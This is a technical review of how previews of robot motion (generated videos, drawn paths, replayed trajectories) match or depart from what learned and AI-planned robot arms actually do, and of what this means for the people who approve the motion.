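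A video can look physically plausible and still show the wrong outcome. Li and colleagues tested whether videos looked believable, and people saw interaction faults in just 7.5% of those from GE-Sim 2.0. Duan and colleagues tested whether videos matched the real outcome, and in their WorldOracle tests the same model satisfied only 73% of the outcome checks in the first 30 seconds. The tasks and video lengths also differed between the studies. An approver watching a preview can judge only whether it looks believable. If the preview shows a smooth lift but the real cup would slip from the gripper, she has no reason to object.

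DreamTrue's developers also tested it against known outcomes in simulation. They used 240 action sequences from four VLAs and asked people whether each generated video showed success. The success rates estimated from DreamTrue's videos were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.9 for the baseline. The baseline tended to overestimate success most for policies that usually failed. Like most tests of digital twins, this one compared averages rather than single runs.

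### When the video and the actions disagree

With a world action model, the preview can also be wrong because the actions generated with the video may not produce what it shows, even if that is physically possible.

Zhou and colleagues encountered this when they tried to improve world action models by training them on their own output. From the same starting image and instruction, a model could generate both successful and unsuccessful videos. Some of the successful ones came with actions that would not have achieved what the video showed. The researchers therefore applied two checks before using a video for training:

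1. A vision-language model described the scene and judged whether the robot had completed the task in the video.
2. An inverse dynamics model inferred the actions from the video. The software compared them with the actions the world action model had generated, and rejected the example if the average squared difference was above a fixed limit.

One task was to put two toy ducks into matching bowls. The first check rejected a video in which the blue duck went into the pink bowl. Another video showed the ducks in the right bowls and passed the first check, but the second check rejected it because its actions didn't match what it showed. An approver watching only the videos could have caught the first mistake but not the second.

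The table shows how well a model called Cosmos3 performed seven unfamiliar simulated tasks after four rounds of training on examples selected in different ways.

| Examples used for training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, before self-training | 26.9% |
| Videos that showed the completed task | 43.7% |
| Videos that also matched their actions | 68.0% |
| Videos whose actions completed the task in a simulator | 72.7% |

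These figures are the trained policy's success rates and don't measure preview accuracy. But the rise from 43.7% to 68.0% suggests that many convincing videos were paired with poor actions, and that comparing each video with its actions removed a good number of these pairs. On a real arm, training with both checks raised average success on three longer tasks from 20.0% to 76.7%, with ten attempts per task.

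The study also shows why not every world action model can give an approver a video of the whole task. Like other learned policies, these models normally receive new camera images after each short stretch of motion. To generate a complete run without those images, Zhou and colleagues had to train the model to predict the robot's position at the end of each stretch and to keep using the first image as a reference.

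Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Foresight Actionable*, examined the internals of a world action model to find out how it could produce a good video but a bad action. The model has one network that generates video and another, the action head, that chooses the robot's motion. The action head uses internal features from the video network after a single processing step, before the video is finished. Any video shown to an approver would therefore need further steps that have no effect on the robot's actions.

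The researchers told the robot to put a banana in a box and measured which parts of the image the action head used. The model generated a plausible video of the right hand reaching for the banana. But the action head gave much of its weight to the motionless left hand and the table, and too little to the place where the right hand would touch the banana.

To check whether this affected the motion, they replaced the features at one image location at a time and measured how much the chosen action changed. In one example, the most influential region showed a person in the background. A passer-by could therefore alter the grasp without making the preview look less convincing.

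Averaged over the annotated examples, however, replacing features near the hand and object with average values changed the action 8.4 times as much as replacing background features did. Qiu and colleagues raised this ratio to 10.3 by training the video network to produce features more like those of DINOv2, an image model that separates objects and surfaces more clearly. A real humanoid's success rate on familiar tasks rose from 34% to 80%. The researchers say their method only partly closes the gap between video and action. Their success rates don't measure how closely the robot's motion matched its video.

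### Checking a video against its actions

An inverse dynamics model can also check a preview while the world model is generating it. Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, trained one network to work in both directions, generating frames from actions and recovering actions from frames. During a preview, the policy proposes actions a₁ to a_l, and the network generates the matching frames. It then estimates actions â₁ to â_l from those frames and calculates

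U = (1/l) Σ ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖.

If U exceeds a set limit, the software ends the preview, because the arm in the video is no longer making the motion the policy specified. For an approver, a video that stops after eight seconds would be more useful than one that continues for another 12 with the wrong motion. Tseng and colleagues treat U as a rough sign of reliability, not a probability of error. The network learns to recover actions from real frames and may be less accurate on generated ones.

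The researchers used the system to predict how well seven versions of π0.5 would clear a table. Each version acted on the generated images, and people judged whether it followed the instruction, lifted the object and put it in the right place. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.929. For the familiar table-clearing task it was 0.984, compared with 0.730 to 0.897 for three other world models. When the task swapped the objects' destinations, the correlation fell to 0.870, almost the same as the best alternative's 0.871.

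Those figures reflect the whole system, which also learned to keep different camera views consistent, so they don't show how much stopping bad previews helped. They also combine three measures of success for each policy. If lifting an object is generally easier than placing it, that difference alone can raise the correlation. The videos did reproduce some of the policies' real mistakes.

Comparing actions also misses the errors that WorldOracle found most often. For example, the arm in the video may follow every command exactly while the cup sticks to a gripper that should have missed it. The inverse dynamics model then recovers the correct arm motion, U stays low, and the preview passes.

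### Adding simulated physics to the video

Detecting a cup that moves wrongly requires an independent prediction of how it should move. *VPTwin* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gets this prediction from a digital twin, which GPT-6 Astra codes based on a real demonstration. Because friction and weight are uncertain, the software runs the proposed actions ten times, varying the physical settings and slightly changing the objects' positions. A video model then generates one realistic prediction from all ten runs and the real camera images.

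The researchers also reduced optimism bias by simulating failures, for example by moving the gripper off-target or opening it early. They trained the video model on these failures alongside successful real demonstrations, so they didn't need to stage failed grasps with real objects.

Xiao and colleagues compared their system with IWS, a similar video model that had no simulated runs to guide it. Across six kinds of task, their system's average squared pixel error was 0.007, compared with 0.016 for IWS. On four of the tasks, using twins written by the AI model, it was 0.006, compared with 0.016. A standard measure of how realistic the videos looked improved by only about 4% in the six-task test. Pixel error is a weak guide to what an approver needs. A cup fills a small part of the image, so a video could show it in the wrong place and still match the kitchen almost perfectly.

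VPTwin previews the whole task before the robot moves. An AI model proposes each stage, then checks both the simulation and the generated video for success. If either check fails, the model revises the action up to three times, and if no version passes, the robot does not move. Once every stage has passed, the robot carries out the complete trajectory. A human could do the checking instead without changing the rest of the process, and she would be approving a fixed sequence of joint positions, as with a conventional planner. But if she watched only the final video, she would not see how much the results of the ten simulated runs varied. The video would show one outcome even if the cup stayed upright in six runs and fell in four.

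## Why a learned policy's motion departs from its preview

An approver might watch a preview in which a learned policy has the arm grasp a cup from the side and carry it past a wine glass. The real motion can differ because the policy draws new random numbers, receives new camera images, or switches modes between action chunks, or because the gripper moves something it touches.

### A fresh random sample

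If the preview and the real run start from different random noise, they can disagree even when nothing in the kitchen has changed. Suppose the policy grasps the cup by the rim with probability p and from the side otherwise. Two independent samples show different grasps with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is 50% if the policy has no preference and 18% if it uses the rim only one time in ten.

Refusing bad previews doesn't help here, because the preview doesn't determine which grasp the arm will use in the actual run. If an approver refuses every preview of a rim grasp and accepts every preview of a side grasp, the arm will still take the rim in 10% of the runs she approves, as often as if she had accepted every preview without looking. The previews may teach her that this policy sometimes uses the rim, and she may then decide not to use the policy at all.

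Engineers can keep random starting noise from changing the first chunk of actions by saving the noise used for the preview and reusing it when the robot moves. A flow-matching policy produces the same chunk from the same noise and inputs. The second chunk may still differ because it also depends on a camera image that the preview software had to predict.

### A new query on a new image

How much a wrong guess matters depends on the moment. Park, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention*, measure how strongly a policy's choice of action a depends on small changes in the observation o:

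Att(o) = E[‖∇ₒ log π(a | o)‖²].

The gradient ∇ₒ measures how fast the log-probability of an action changes with the observation, and E averages the gradient's squared size over the actions the policy might choose. Where the value is high, a slightly different image noticeably changes the distribution of actions. In the simulated task Tool Hang, the value rose when the robot was grasping or inserting an object.

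A preview made from rendered or generated images is therefore probably least reliable around the grasp, which is the part the approver most needs to judge correctly. A slightly wrong image may hardly matter while the arm is still crossing the counter.

Park and colleagues use the measure to vary how long the robot follows each chunk. They assume that disturbances build up after every camera image, with a standard deviation proportional to Δ^γ after Δ seconds, and work out the best query rate for a fixed total number of queries. This rate is proportional to Att(o)^(1/(2γ+1)), so if γ is ½, a policy that becomes four times as sensitive should query twice as often. The adaptive schedule raised success rates in simulation and on a real robot without increasing the average number of queries. Under this schedule, the robot keeps to a displayed path for the shortest time during the grasp.

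### Consecutive chunks that disagree

Successive chunks of predicted actions overlap and can disagree. *SEAM* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran π0.5 on ten long simulated tabletop tasks. The policy predicted 50 actions at a time and the robot executed ten before the next query, so the last 40 actions of each chunk covered the same moments as the first 40 of the next. Because the policy generates each chunk from separate noise, one may continue towards the side of a cup while the next heads for the rim. The arm may then reverse abruptly or, in milder cases, continue in the same direction from a slightly shifted position.

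Zhan and colleagues looked for the joins between chunks of actions by calculating the jerk at each step, ‖a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}‖, which is zero when the actions change at a steady rate. The jerk averaged 0.195 at the joins and 0.094 inside chunks. A preview of one chunk is smooth partly because it contains no joins.

The proposed remedy, SEAM, uses the unexecuted end of the old chunk as a guide. The policy takes ten steps to turn noise into a new chunk. After each step, the software moves the chunk's first 20 actions towards the guide, which it scales to match the remaining noise. This correction closes 2% of the gap after the first step and 20% after the last. The table compares SEAM with two older methods. RTC treats part of the new chunk as already fixed and fills in the rest, while temporal ensembling averages the overlapping predictions.

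| Method | Jerk between chunks | Jerk within chunks | Task success | Computing time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 0.195 | 0.094 | 94.8% | 282 ms |
| Temporal ensembling | 0.031 | 0.031 | 82.7% | 282 ms |
| RTC | 0.090 | 0.075 | 95.1% | 345 ms |
| SEAM | 0.141 | 0.074 | 95.7% | 286 ms |

Averaging the predicted paths gave the smoothest motion but the lowest success rate. The average of a path to the left of an object and a path to the right may run straight into the object. Averaging also requires querying the policy at every step instead of every tenth step.

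RTC and SEAM should make previews more accurate too, since the robot becomes more likely to carry out the part of the old chunk that it would otherwise discard. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure this. Real changes of mode and small offsets both contribute to jerk, so we can't work out how many switches SEAM prevented from its 28% reduction in jerk at the joins. A policy that stays close to its old prediction may also react more slowly if somebody moves the cup.

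A switch can also have a cause that smoothing won't fix. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trace-Focused Diffusion Policy for Multi-Modal Action Disambiguation in Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* that nearly identical images can recur at different stages of a job. If the robot had to carry the cup to the shelf and later bring it back, it would pass the halfway point twice with the cup in its gripper. The image wouldn't show which way to go, so a policy that receives only the current image may choose either direction.

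Hu and colleagues draw the arm's past path onto the camera image, so that two moments with the same camera view look different to the policy. On a real arm, this method outperformed an ordinary diffusion policy by 80.56% on tasks with repeated views, such as pressing keyboard keys in order. Feeding the policy its recent actions as extra numbers could make it perform worse than the ordinary version.

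### Contact that moves things

Even if a policy never changes its mode, its motion can depart from the preview when the gripper touches the cup. If one finger arrives slightly early and turns the cup by 15°, a handle that reaches 7 cm from the cup's centre moves by about 18 mm, nearly all of the 20 mm gap beside the wine glass in the preview. The policy then plans its next chunk for the turned cup, and may correct the error or add to it.

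*GT-VLA* (Zhong, Peng and Vishwanath, 2026) classifies the failures of a real arm that moved toy vegetables between plates and baskets. In tasks with four pick or place steps, execution errors, such as slipping grasps, accounted for 41.7% of the failures. The arm had received correct guidance in these cases, so a preview of its intended path would have looked fine.

### Forty queries in 20 seconds

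In the headset study by Jiang and colleagues, the display showed 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of motion, and the robot executed ten of them before the next query. A 20-second task would therefore take 40 queries, and the robot would follow only half a second of the first display, or 2.5% of the task.

Suppose each query has a 1% chance of starting an unexpected mode, and that the queries are independent. The chance that a run contains at least one is

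1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33.

A policy that behaves as expected at 99% of queries would surprise the approver in a third of runs. To reduce that to one run in 20, the chance of unexpected behavior at each query would have to fall to 0.13%. Executing all 30 actions of each chunk would cut the number of queries to 14 and the share of runs with a surprise to 13%, but the robot would then go 1.5 seconds between camera images.

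Without the independence assumption, a 1% chance of an unexpected mode at each of 40 queries means that anywhere from 1% to 40% of runs could contain one. The share is 1% if, for example, glare on the cup causes an unexpected mode at every query in one run out of 100 and none occur in the other 99. It is 40% if no run contains more than one.

Real queries depend on one another, partly because the same lighting and misplaced jar appear in image after image. Once the arm has moved to the side of the cup, later images tend to make a side grasp more likely. SEAM and RTC also deliberately link chunks, and a confusing view can cause the same mistake each time it returns, as in Hu and colleagues' example. The risk per query also varies, and if sensitivity to the image is a guide, much of it falls in the few queries around the grasp. The 33% therefore illustrates how small risks add up, but finding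 the real figure for a policy requires counting complete runs.

### How many previews would be enough

Because one sample can mislead, the software can draw many chunks from the same image, or simulate the whole job many times, and display the results together. This works well for common behaviours but badly for rare ones, because a behaviour with probability p is missing from all n independent previews with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

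| Probability of the behaviour | Missing from one preview | Missing from ten | Previews needed to see it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 299 |

Even if ten previews all show a side grasp, the robot may still grasp the rim when it executes the task. A policy that grasps the rim 26% of the time would show only side grasps in about one of every 20 sets of ten previews.

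Sampling action chunks from a single image takes modest computation, but the chunks cover only the next second or two. Simulating the whole job again requires substitute images each time the policy is queried. 1X's world model takes about 48 seconds to generate a video of a 20-second job, so generating 59 would take about 47 minutes.

An approver also couldn't inspect 59 arms drawn over one counter. A more practical display would group the samples by mode and draw one path per mode, labeled with its share of the total, such as 52 side grasps and seven rim grasps. She could then accept the motion when the cup is empty and refuse it when the cup holds hot tea, a decision that no single preview allows.

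### Estimating the spread from one chunk

Some methods estimate a policy's uncertainty without drawing many samples. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, examine the velocity field that a flow-matching policy follows from noise to actions. They stop at τ = 0.9, when the chunk is nearly finished, and ask whether slightly different chunks would be converging at that point. For the i-th action, the estimate is

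Uᵢ = ((1 − τ)² / τ) · [D + (1 − τ) Tr(∂vᵢ / ∂aᵢ)],

where D is the number of values in one action and vᵢ is the velocity of that action. The trace, Tr, adds up how fast each value's velocity changes as the value itself changes. If all nearby chunks are heading for exactly the same action, the trace is −D / (1 − τ), the bracket is zero, and so is the uncertainty. If they are staying apart, Uᵢ is larger.

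Producing a chunk and its uncertainty took 204 ms, compared with 68 ms for an ordinary chunk and 583 ms for an older method that draws 20 chunks and measures how much they vary. Ben-Ami and colleagues used the estimate to decide when the robot should query the policy again. On a simulated benchmark with displaced objects, the robot succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 48.7% using the 20-sample method and 47.2% when it always executed ten actions. These gains are small, so the main benefit is that the estimate is faster to produce than with the 20-sample method.

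The estimate measures the spread around the path the policy has already chosen and largely ignores other modes, which is an important omission for an approver. When the robot had to put two coffee pots on a stove, it could start with either pot. The 20-sample method gave much higher uncertainty for this task than for others, while the new estimate rose only slightly. Ben-Ami and colleagues consider this an advantage, since having two good options is no reason to query again.

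An estimate of variation made around the previewed grasp can be much smaller than the policy's full variation. Suppose the policy chooses equally between two grasp points on opposite sides of a cup, 10 cm apart, and varies around each with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The standard deviation over all its grasps is √(0.5² + 5²) ≈ 5.02 cm, but an estimate made around the previewed grasp gives about 0.5 cm. A band drawn around the preview from that estimate would be narrow, even though the arm could still go to the other side of the cup.

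A display could avoid this by treating the choice of mode and the variation within it separately. Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, use a diffusion model that produces a small set of trajectories, one per mode, and a probability for each. A second network surrounds every trajectory with a tube that widens where the motion is less certain. The model's prediction has the form

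p(y) ≈ Σₖ πₖ N(y; μₖ, Σₖ),

where πₖ is the probability of mode k, μₖ is its central trajectory and N is a normal distribution whose spread, Σₖ, sets the width of the tube.

The second network learns these widths from how sharply the diffusion model's probability falls as a trajectory moves away from the centre. This takes heavy computation during training but little afterwards. In forecasts of pedestrians' paths 12 steps ahead, the tubes fitted the actual paths better than tubes based on 256 samples, scoring −60.6 against −43.6 (lower is better). Xue and colleagues also used the method to guide a real arm through a cluttered pick-and-place task.

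The tubes were designed for motion-control software, not for people. An existing VLA also doesn't provide modes and their probabilities, so engineers would have to train a model to produce them. Even then, each prediction starts from the situation at one moment, so it wouldn't include a slip that happens later.

### Reading several possible paths

There is little evidence on how well people would read such a display. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), a study of how robots might express doubt through movement, reviews earlier methods and finds that most reduce uncertainty to an on-or-off state, a single probability, a warning of failure or one hesitant gesture. None of these would show an approver that the arm may come from the side or from above. The review also cites Schömbs and colleagues, who found that the form of an uncertainty display affects people's judgements when a robot helps them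 decide.

Weather forecasters face a similar choice when they show where a hurricane may go. They can draw many possible tracks or a cone that widens with time. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* compared the two. In line with their earlier work, the researchers expected people who saw the cone to think the storm itself was growing, and people who saw separate tracks to judge the storm weaker where the tracks were further apart.

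People could misread robot displays in the same ways. An approver might mistake a widening tube for the space the arm will fill, and refuse a safe motion because the tube touches the wine glass. She might also read a fan of thin lines as a light or hesitant movement. Whether people make these mistakes with robots is an open question, and the hurricane experiment used storms on a map, not 3D motion beside real objects.

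### Paths drawn on the camera image

A learned policy is also easier to preview if it draws its intended path, called a visual trace, before it acts. *MolmoAct: Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that first estimates the depth of the scene, then draws a path for the gripper on the camera image, and finally produces actions that depend on both.

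The trace has up to five points. The first is the gripper's current position, the last is its intended position at the end of the job, and the others are evenly spaced in time between them. Unlike an action chunk, the trace covers the whole remaining task, though coarsely. For a 20-second job, five points would be five seconds apart, and the straight lines between them can't show exactly how the cup will pass the glass. The model also draws a new trace each time it reasons, which in some simulated tests was after every eight actions.

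An approver who dislikes the trace can draw another. The software overlays the new line on the camera image, and the model chooses its actions from the marked image. Lee and colleagues tested this with a clean bowl, a dirty bowl and the ambiguous instruction to pick up "the bowl". When the model's trace led to one bowl, people tried to redirect the arm to the other. They scored 75% when they drew a path, 33 points more than when they described the change in their own words. Another VLA, π0-FAST, scored 29 points lower again with spoken-style instructions.

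Each model had only 15 trials, and the score gave credit for partial progress. The results show that a drawn line is a good way to tell the robot which bowl to take, but not how closely the gripper followed the line, which an approver would want to know if she had drawn it to avoid a glass.

Zhong and colleagues' GT-VLA comes closer to an answer. A general-purpose vision-language model divides the job into steps and marks a target point on the image for each. A smaller network draws a path from the gripper to the target, and the policy receives the image with the path on it. The system draws a new path after every two action chunks.

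The researchers sometimes hid the scene during training and left only the path visible, to make the policy follow the path. They also bent some paths slightly and removed others, so that the policy could cope with a bad path. These aims conflict, because a policy that can ignore a path when it leads into an obstacle can also depart from a path that somebody has approved.

On simulated tasks that were new to it, GT-VLA succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 15.8% for π0.5. Zhong and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. Only 0.6 to 8.3% of failures, depending on the test, came from not following the path. In simulation, 36.5% came from paths that were themselves wrong, and an approver could have caught at least some of those on the display.

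These percentages don't measure distance from the path either. A gripper that strayed by 3 cm and still picked up the right object would not count as a failure.

About 20% of failures came from the loss of depth in a flat image. A camera records the direction of a point but not its distance. A point 10 cm to the side of the camera's axis and 1 m away lands on the same pixel as one 8 cm to the side and 80 cm away. A line drawn on the image can therefore represent a path that passes in front of the wine glass or one that goes through it. Both the approver and the policy may misinterpret the line. Zhong and colleagues suggest using several cameras or drawing the path in 3D.

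GT-VLA offers a natural moment for approval. Its vision-language model takes about five seconds to choose a target at the start of each step, so a person could check the target and the path without adding much to the wait. The person wouldn't need to place a target precisely. With targets shifted by up to 32 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, GT-VLA still generally outperformed the alternatives. With shifts of up to 64 pixels, the target often landed on the wrong object and success fell sharply.

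### When a policy encodes a cue without following it

A model can draw a path that does little to help it act. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, trained a model to learn a new task from a few examples and to draw a trace before each set of actions. On 18 unfamiliar simulated tasks, it averaged 33.34% success when it drew traces and 54.05% when it skipped them. In kitchen scenes the rates were 20.00% and 60.22%, while in one set of simpler tasks they were almost the same.

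This is partly because Nguyen and colleagues hid a random share of the traces during training so that the model wouldn't depend on them too heavily. The drop in success suggests that the model's own traces did affect its actions, often for the worse. An approver who insisted on seeing the path would have been using the less capable version of the robot.

Policies can also encode a cue without acting on it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, gave four policies a familiar scene but changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the robot went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0%. On a real arm, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

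The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of these two VLAs, and the classifiers identified the newly named object almost perfectly, so the new instruction had not been lost. But the words had little influence on the motion. By one measure, they contributed 9.7% of the input to π0.5's action network in the real-world tests, and 13.5% to GR00T's. Training on the robot's tasks had also made the internal activity depend more on the scene and less on the named object. The researchers don't claim to have found the cause. One likely factor is that each training scene usually came with the same task, so a policy could do well without relying much on the words.

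That study used a language cue, and a drawn path may work better because it becomes part of the image. GT-VLA partly supports this. When Zhong and colleagues fed the target point directly into the policy without drawing a path, average success fell from 43.8% to 30.9%, and the arm sometimes repeated memorised motions even though the target was correct.

These results affect what a preview should be made from. Suppose the approver asks for the jar instead of the cup, and a display reads the target from the policy's internal activity. The display could correctly report "jar" while the arm reached for the cup. A preview drawn from the policy's action chunk would show the arm turning towards the cup, and she could refuse the motion.

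## Holding the robot to the motion that was approved

Engineers can have the robot execute the exact motion it previewed, instead of trying to forecast the motion better. The software plans the whole movement, shows it, and sends the same stored trajectory to the motors once someone approves it. Conventional planners already work this way, and some recent systems do the same with movements chosen by a general-purpose AI model. This prevents a new random sample or a change of mode from altering the motion after approval. But the cup can still slip, and the stored trajectory won't adjust if somebody moves the cup.

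### How Auriga turns a preview into a command

StellarEdge AI's Auriga, in which GPT-6 Astra reviews its own proposed movements for a simulated robot, works as follows:

1. The model describes a complete sequence, such as approaching an object, closing the gripper, lifting, carrying and releasing. It sets the speed of each movement and how precisely it must end.
2. The software compiles the sequence into one trajectory. It makes any adjustments at this stage, so the preview already includes them. If it can't plan one part of the sequence, the robot carries out none of it.
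3. The software draws the gripper's path and the arm's positions on the camera image. It also gives the duration of each part and estimates the clearance between the arms, anything they hold, and the obstacles that the model has declared.
4. If the model accepts the preview, the robot replays the trajectory without replanning.
5. After each movement, the software compares the gripper's measured position with the previewed one. By default it allows an error of 10 mm and 0.15 radians (about 8.6°), but the model can change both limits. If the error is larger, the robot stops and holds its pose. The software then reports which movement failed, by how much, and what remains to be done, along with a new camera view.

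In one episode, the robot was lowering a toy car into a box when its wrist hit a flap, and the arm stopped 8.2 cm from its target height. The collision also pushed the box across the table. The model put the car down, moved the box back and planned new paths that kept the wrists above the flaps.

The timing in the preview can matter as much as the route. In another episode, the model had only 55 time steps left when it noticed that a block was facing the wrong way. Previews showed that its first two planned corrections would take 95 and 57 steps. It shortened the movement before trying it on the robot, and completed the task in 51 steps.

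The model can skip the review to save time, in which case the robot still follows a compiled trajectory, but one that nobody has looked at. The simulation also pauses during the review, so every object stays where it was when the software planned the motion.

### How much the preview helped

Auriga succeeded in 57.7% of 6,300 simulated episodes covering 42 tasks, while the same model succeeded in 22.5% with the benchmark's reference interface. Without the arm, it reached 76.2% in the smaller diagnostic test. Auriga ran the model at high reasoning effort and the reference system ran it at medium, so extra reasoning may explain some of the gain.

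According to the development history, many other changes also contributed to the improvement. The benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 21.5 for the first version to 26.2 for the version that introduced previews, and eventually to 64.0. The largest increase, from 30.0 to 45.5, came when the developers reorganised the software and gave the model each task's specification word for word. The first score came from only 50 episodes, so these increases are a rough guide.

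StellarEdge AI also tested the finished system with features removed one at a time. The full system's results differ in the preview test because that test used a different mix of tasks from the other two.

| Feature removed | Successes without it | Successes with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Preview before motion | 36 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Clearance estimates | 31 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Stop on deviation | 34 of 50 | 36 of 50 |

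The preview raised success by 12 percentage points. With 50 episodes in each condition, the standard error of that difference is about eight points, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Without previews, the model started an average of 4.3 unreviewed motions per episode, and about one of them had a clearance risk that a preview would have reported.

Even in that condition, the software planned each sequence before the arm moved and stopped the arm when it deviated. The comparison therefore measures the value of previewing the trajectory. None of the tests let the arm replan as it moved, so they can't show whether strict replay helps or hurts.

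### The same waypoints on a real arm

*AntiGrounding* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a real UR5e robot arm. The software builds a digital twin of the scene and proposes up to eight short, straight movements of the gripper. If a movement would hit something, the software discards it or keeps only the part before the collision. GPT-6 Astra receives the remaining paths drawn as coloured lines from three viewpoints and scores each one for safety, progress on the task, efficiency and physical plausibility. The software then runs the highest-scoring path in the twin. If that run succeeds, the real arm follows the same waypoints.

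The extra viewpoints helped the model judge the paths. With a single fixed view, success at pouring water fell from 20 of 30 trials to 9.

AntiGrounding succeeded in 57 of 80 trials across eight real tasks, compared with 40 for π0.5. This is weak evidence for replay, because π0.5 had not been trained on these tasks. A third method succeeded in 38 trials. It used the same AI model, simulated checks and waypoint replay as AntiGrounding, but the model picked a path without scoring it in detail, so its lower success rate reflects how the model chose paths.

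The weakness of AntiGrounding is that it plans each new movement from the twin's predicted outcome of the last one, without observing the real scene again. If the cup slips out of the real gripper during the first movement, the simulated gripper still holds it, and every later preview shows the arm carrying a cup that is lying on the counter. The real arm may still follow each previewed path accurately. Li and colleagues list slipping, incorrect friction, deformation and calibration errors among the reasons that real runs differ from simulated ones.

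### Why an exact path can still drop the cup

Auriga's position check tracks the gripper, and so does the example given for the distance d in the earlier definition of preview divergence. Divergence measured this way can be zero even when the cup falls to the floor.

Suppose two fingers each press on the cup with a force N, and the coefficient of friction is μ. They can lift a cup of mass m with an upward acceleration a only if

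2μN ≥ m(g + a),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With N = 4 newtons and μ = 0.4, the fingers can support 3.2 newtons. A 300 g cup weighs 2.9 newtons, so it stays put when the arm is still. If the arm accelerates upward at 1 m/s², the cup needs 3.24 newtons and starts to slip. Losing 300 g hardly affects a robot arm, which may finish the movement within a millimetre of its preview.

Something similar happened when Auriga had to swap the positions of two T-shaped blocks. The right arm finished carrying one block and the software reported the movement complete, but the block had slipped onto the table. The fingers had closed completely, and the new camera image showed where the block was. The model switched to the left arm, picked the block up again and completed the task.

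To catch such failures sooner, Auriga's model can specify how far open the gripper should be after a grasp. If the fingers close too far, the robot stops. This catches an empty gripper but may miss a cup that has tilted and is spilling the tea, because the fingers can still be at the expected width. The model can also schedule a stop to look at the scene, but when the robot stopped after every gripper action, it paused nearly 14 times per episode and succeeded 37 times out of 50 instead of 42.

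*D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) uses such mismatches to correct a digital twin. In one real trial, the simulated gripper lifted a slice of bread while the actual slice stayed in its rack. Depth measurements and the gripper's opening did not match the simulation. The AI planner reduced the bread's thickness in the twin from 20 to 12 mm, and the simulated grasp then failed too. The planner used the corrected twin for its next attempt, whereas AntiGrounding would have continued as if the bread were in the gripper.

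### How much deviation to allow

A looser tolerance stops the robot less often for harmless errors but lets more dangerous ones through. Suppose the preview shows the cup ending a movement 20 mm from the wine glass. Auriga's default limits allow the gripper to be 10 mm out of place and rotated by 0.15 radians, which shifts a point on the cup 10 cm from the fingers by another 15 mm. In the worst case, part of the cup could be 25 mm from its previewed position, enough to hit the glass, with the gripper still within both limits. The software also compares positions only at the end of each movement, so the arm could knock the glass on the way and still pass the check.

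Tighter limits can also stop the robot needlessly. If harmless errors exceed the limit in 5% of movements, and the errors are independent, a job with 12 movements has a 46% chance of at least one needless stop. But a small error can be worth stopping for. When Auriga was about to plug in a charger, the model had set a limit of 3 mm, and the arm stopped with an error of 3.27 mm. Camera measurements then showed that the pins needed a small sideways correction. The arm would have continued under the default position limit.

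StellarEdge AI doesn't count needless stops. With the stopping rule turned off, an average of 0.92 movements per episode ended outside their limits, yet successes fell only from 36 to 34. Many of those deviations were probably harmless or easy to correct. Wen and Wang allow much larger errors on their real robot, with an alert at 3 cm and a stop at 10 cm. An arm could close the 20 mm gap to the wine glass without triggering either.

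Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, describe software that ties each approval to one motion and rechecks the machine's position just before the motion starts. Using a simulated 30-tonne excavator, they compared requiring an exact position match with allowing a tolerance. Requiring an exact match rejected 24 of 120 harmless requests because the machine had drifted by 4 mm. In a separate test with a loaded bucket, the motion started about a second after the check, and the joints had moved slightly in all 52 cases, so an exact match would have rejected every one.

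With a tolerance of about 0.1 radians per joint, the software accepted these motions and made no needless stops in 112 supervised runs. This tolerance is still generous, because an error of 0.1 radians at one joint moves a point five metres from that joint by half a metre. That may be acceptable when dumping soil but would be far too much in a kitchen.

### Checking a learned policy as it moves

A learned policy has no complete trajectory to replay, but software can check each action chunk the policy proposes. In *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), the software compares the current camera images and proposed actions with examples from the policy's training data. It rejects the proposal if similar scenes in the examples led to different actions, or if no example looks similar enough. After two rejections in a row, it gives control to a human operator. It keeps checking the policy's proposals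 while the operator works, and returns control to the policy after two acceptable ones.

Tang and Zhi set the limits from six successful demonstrations kept out of training. While the policy is in control, the limits correspond to the worst 5% of scores in those demonstrations. A higher percentage would catch more errors but also interrupt more good runs. The robot takes 30 actions a second and the software checks five times a second, so the robot carries out about six more actions between the first rejection and the second.

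To test the switching, the researchers moved a box by 5 cm while a real two-armed robot was trying to open its lid. They ran each method ten times with this disturbance and ten times without. LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger are older methods for deciding when a person should take over.

| Method | Failures missed | Undisturbed runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 0% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 60% | 80% |
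| RND-DAgger | 20% | 90% |
| AutoIntervene without the image comparison | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows why checking the motion alone isn't enough. After the box moved, the policy kept proposing actions that looked normal, and only the camera images showed that they no longer suited the scene. Comparing the arm with an approved path would also miss this mismatch.

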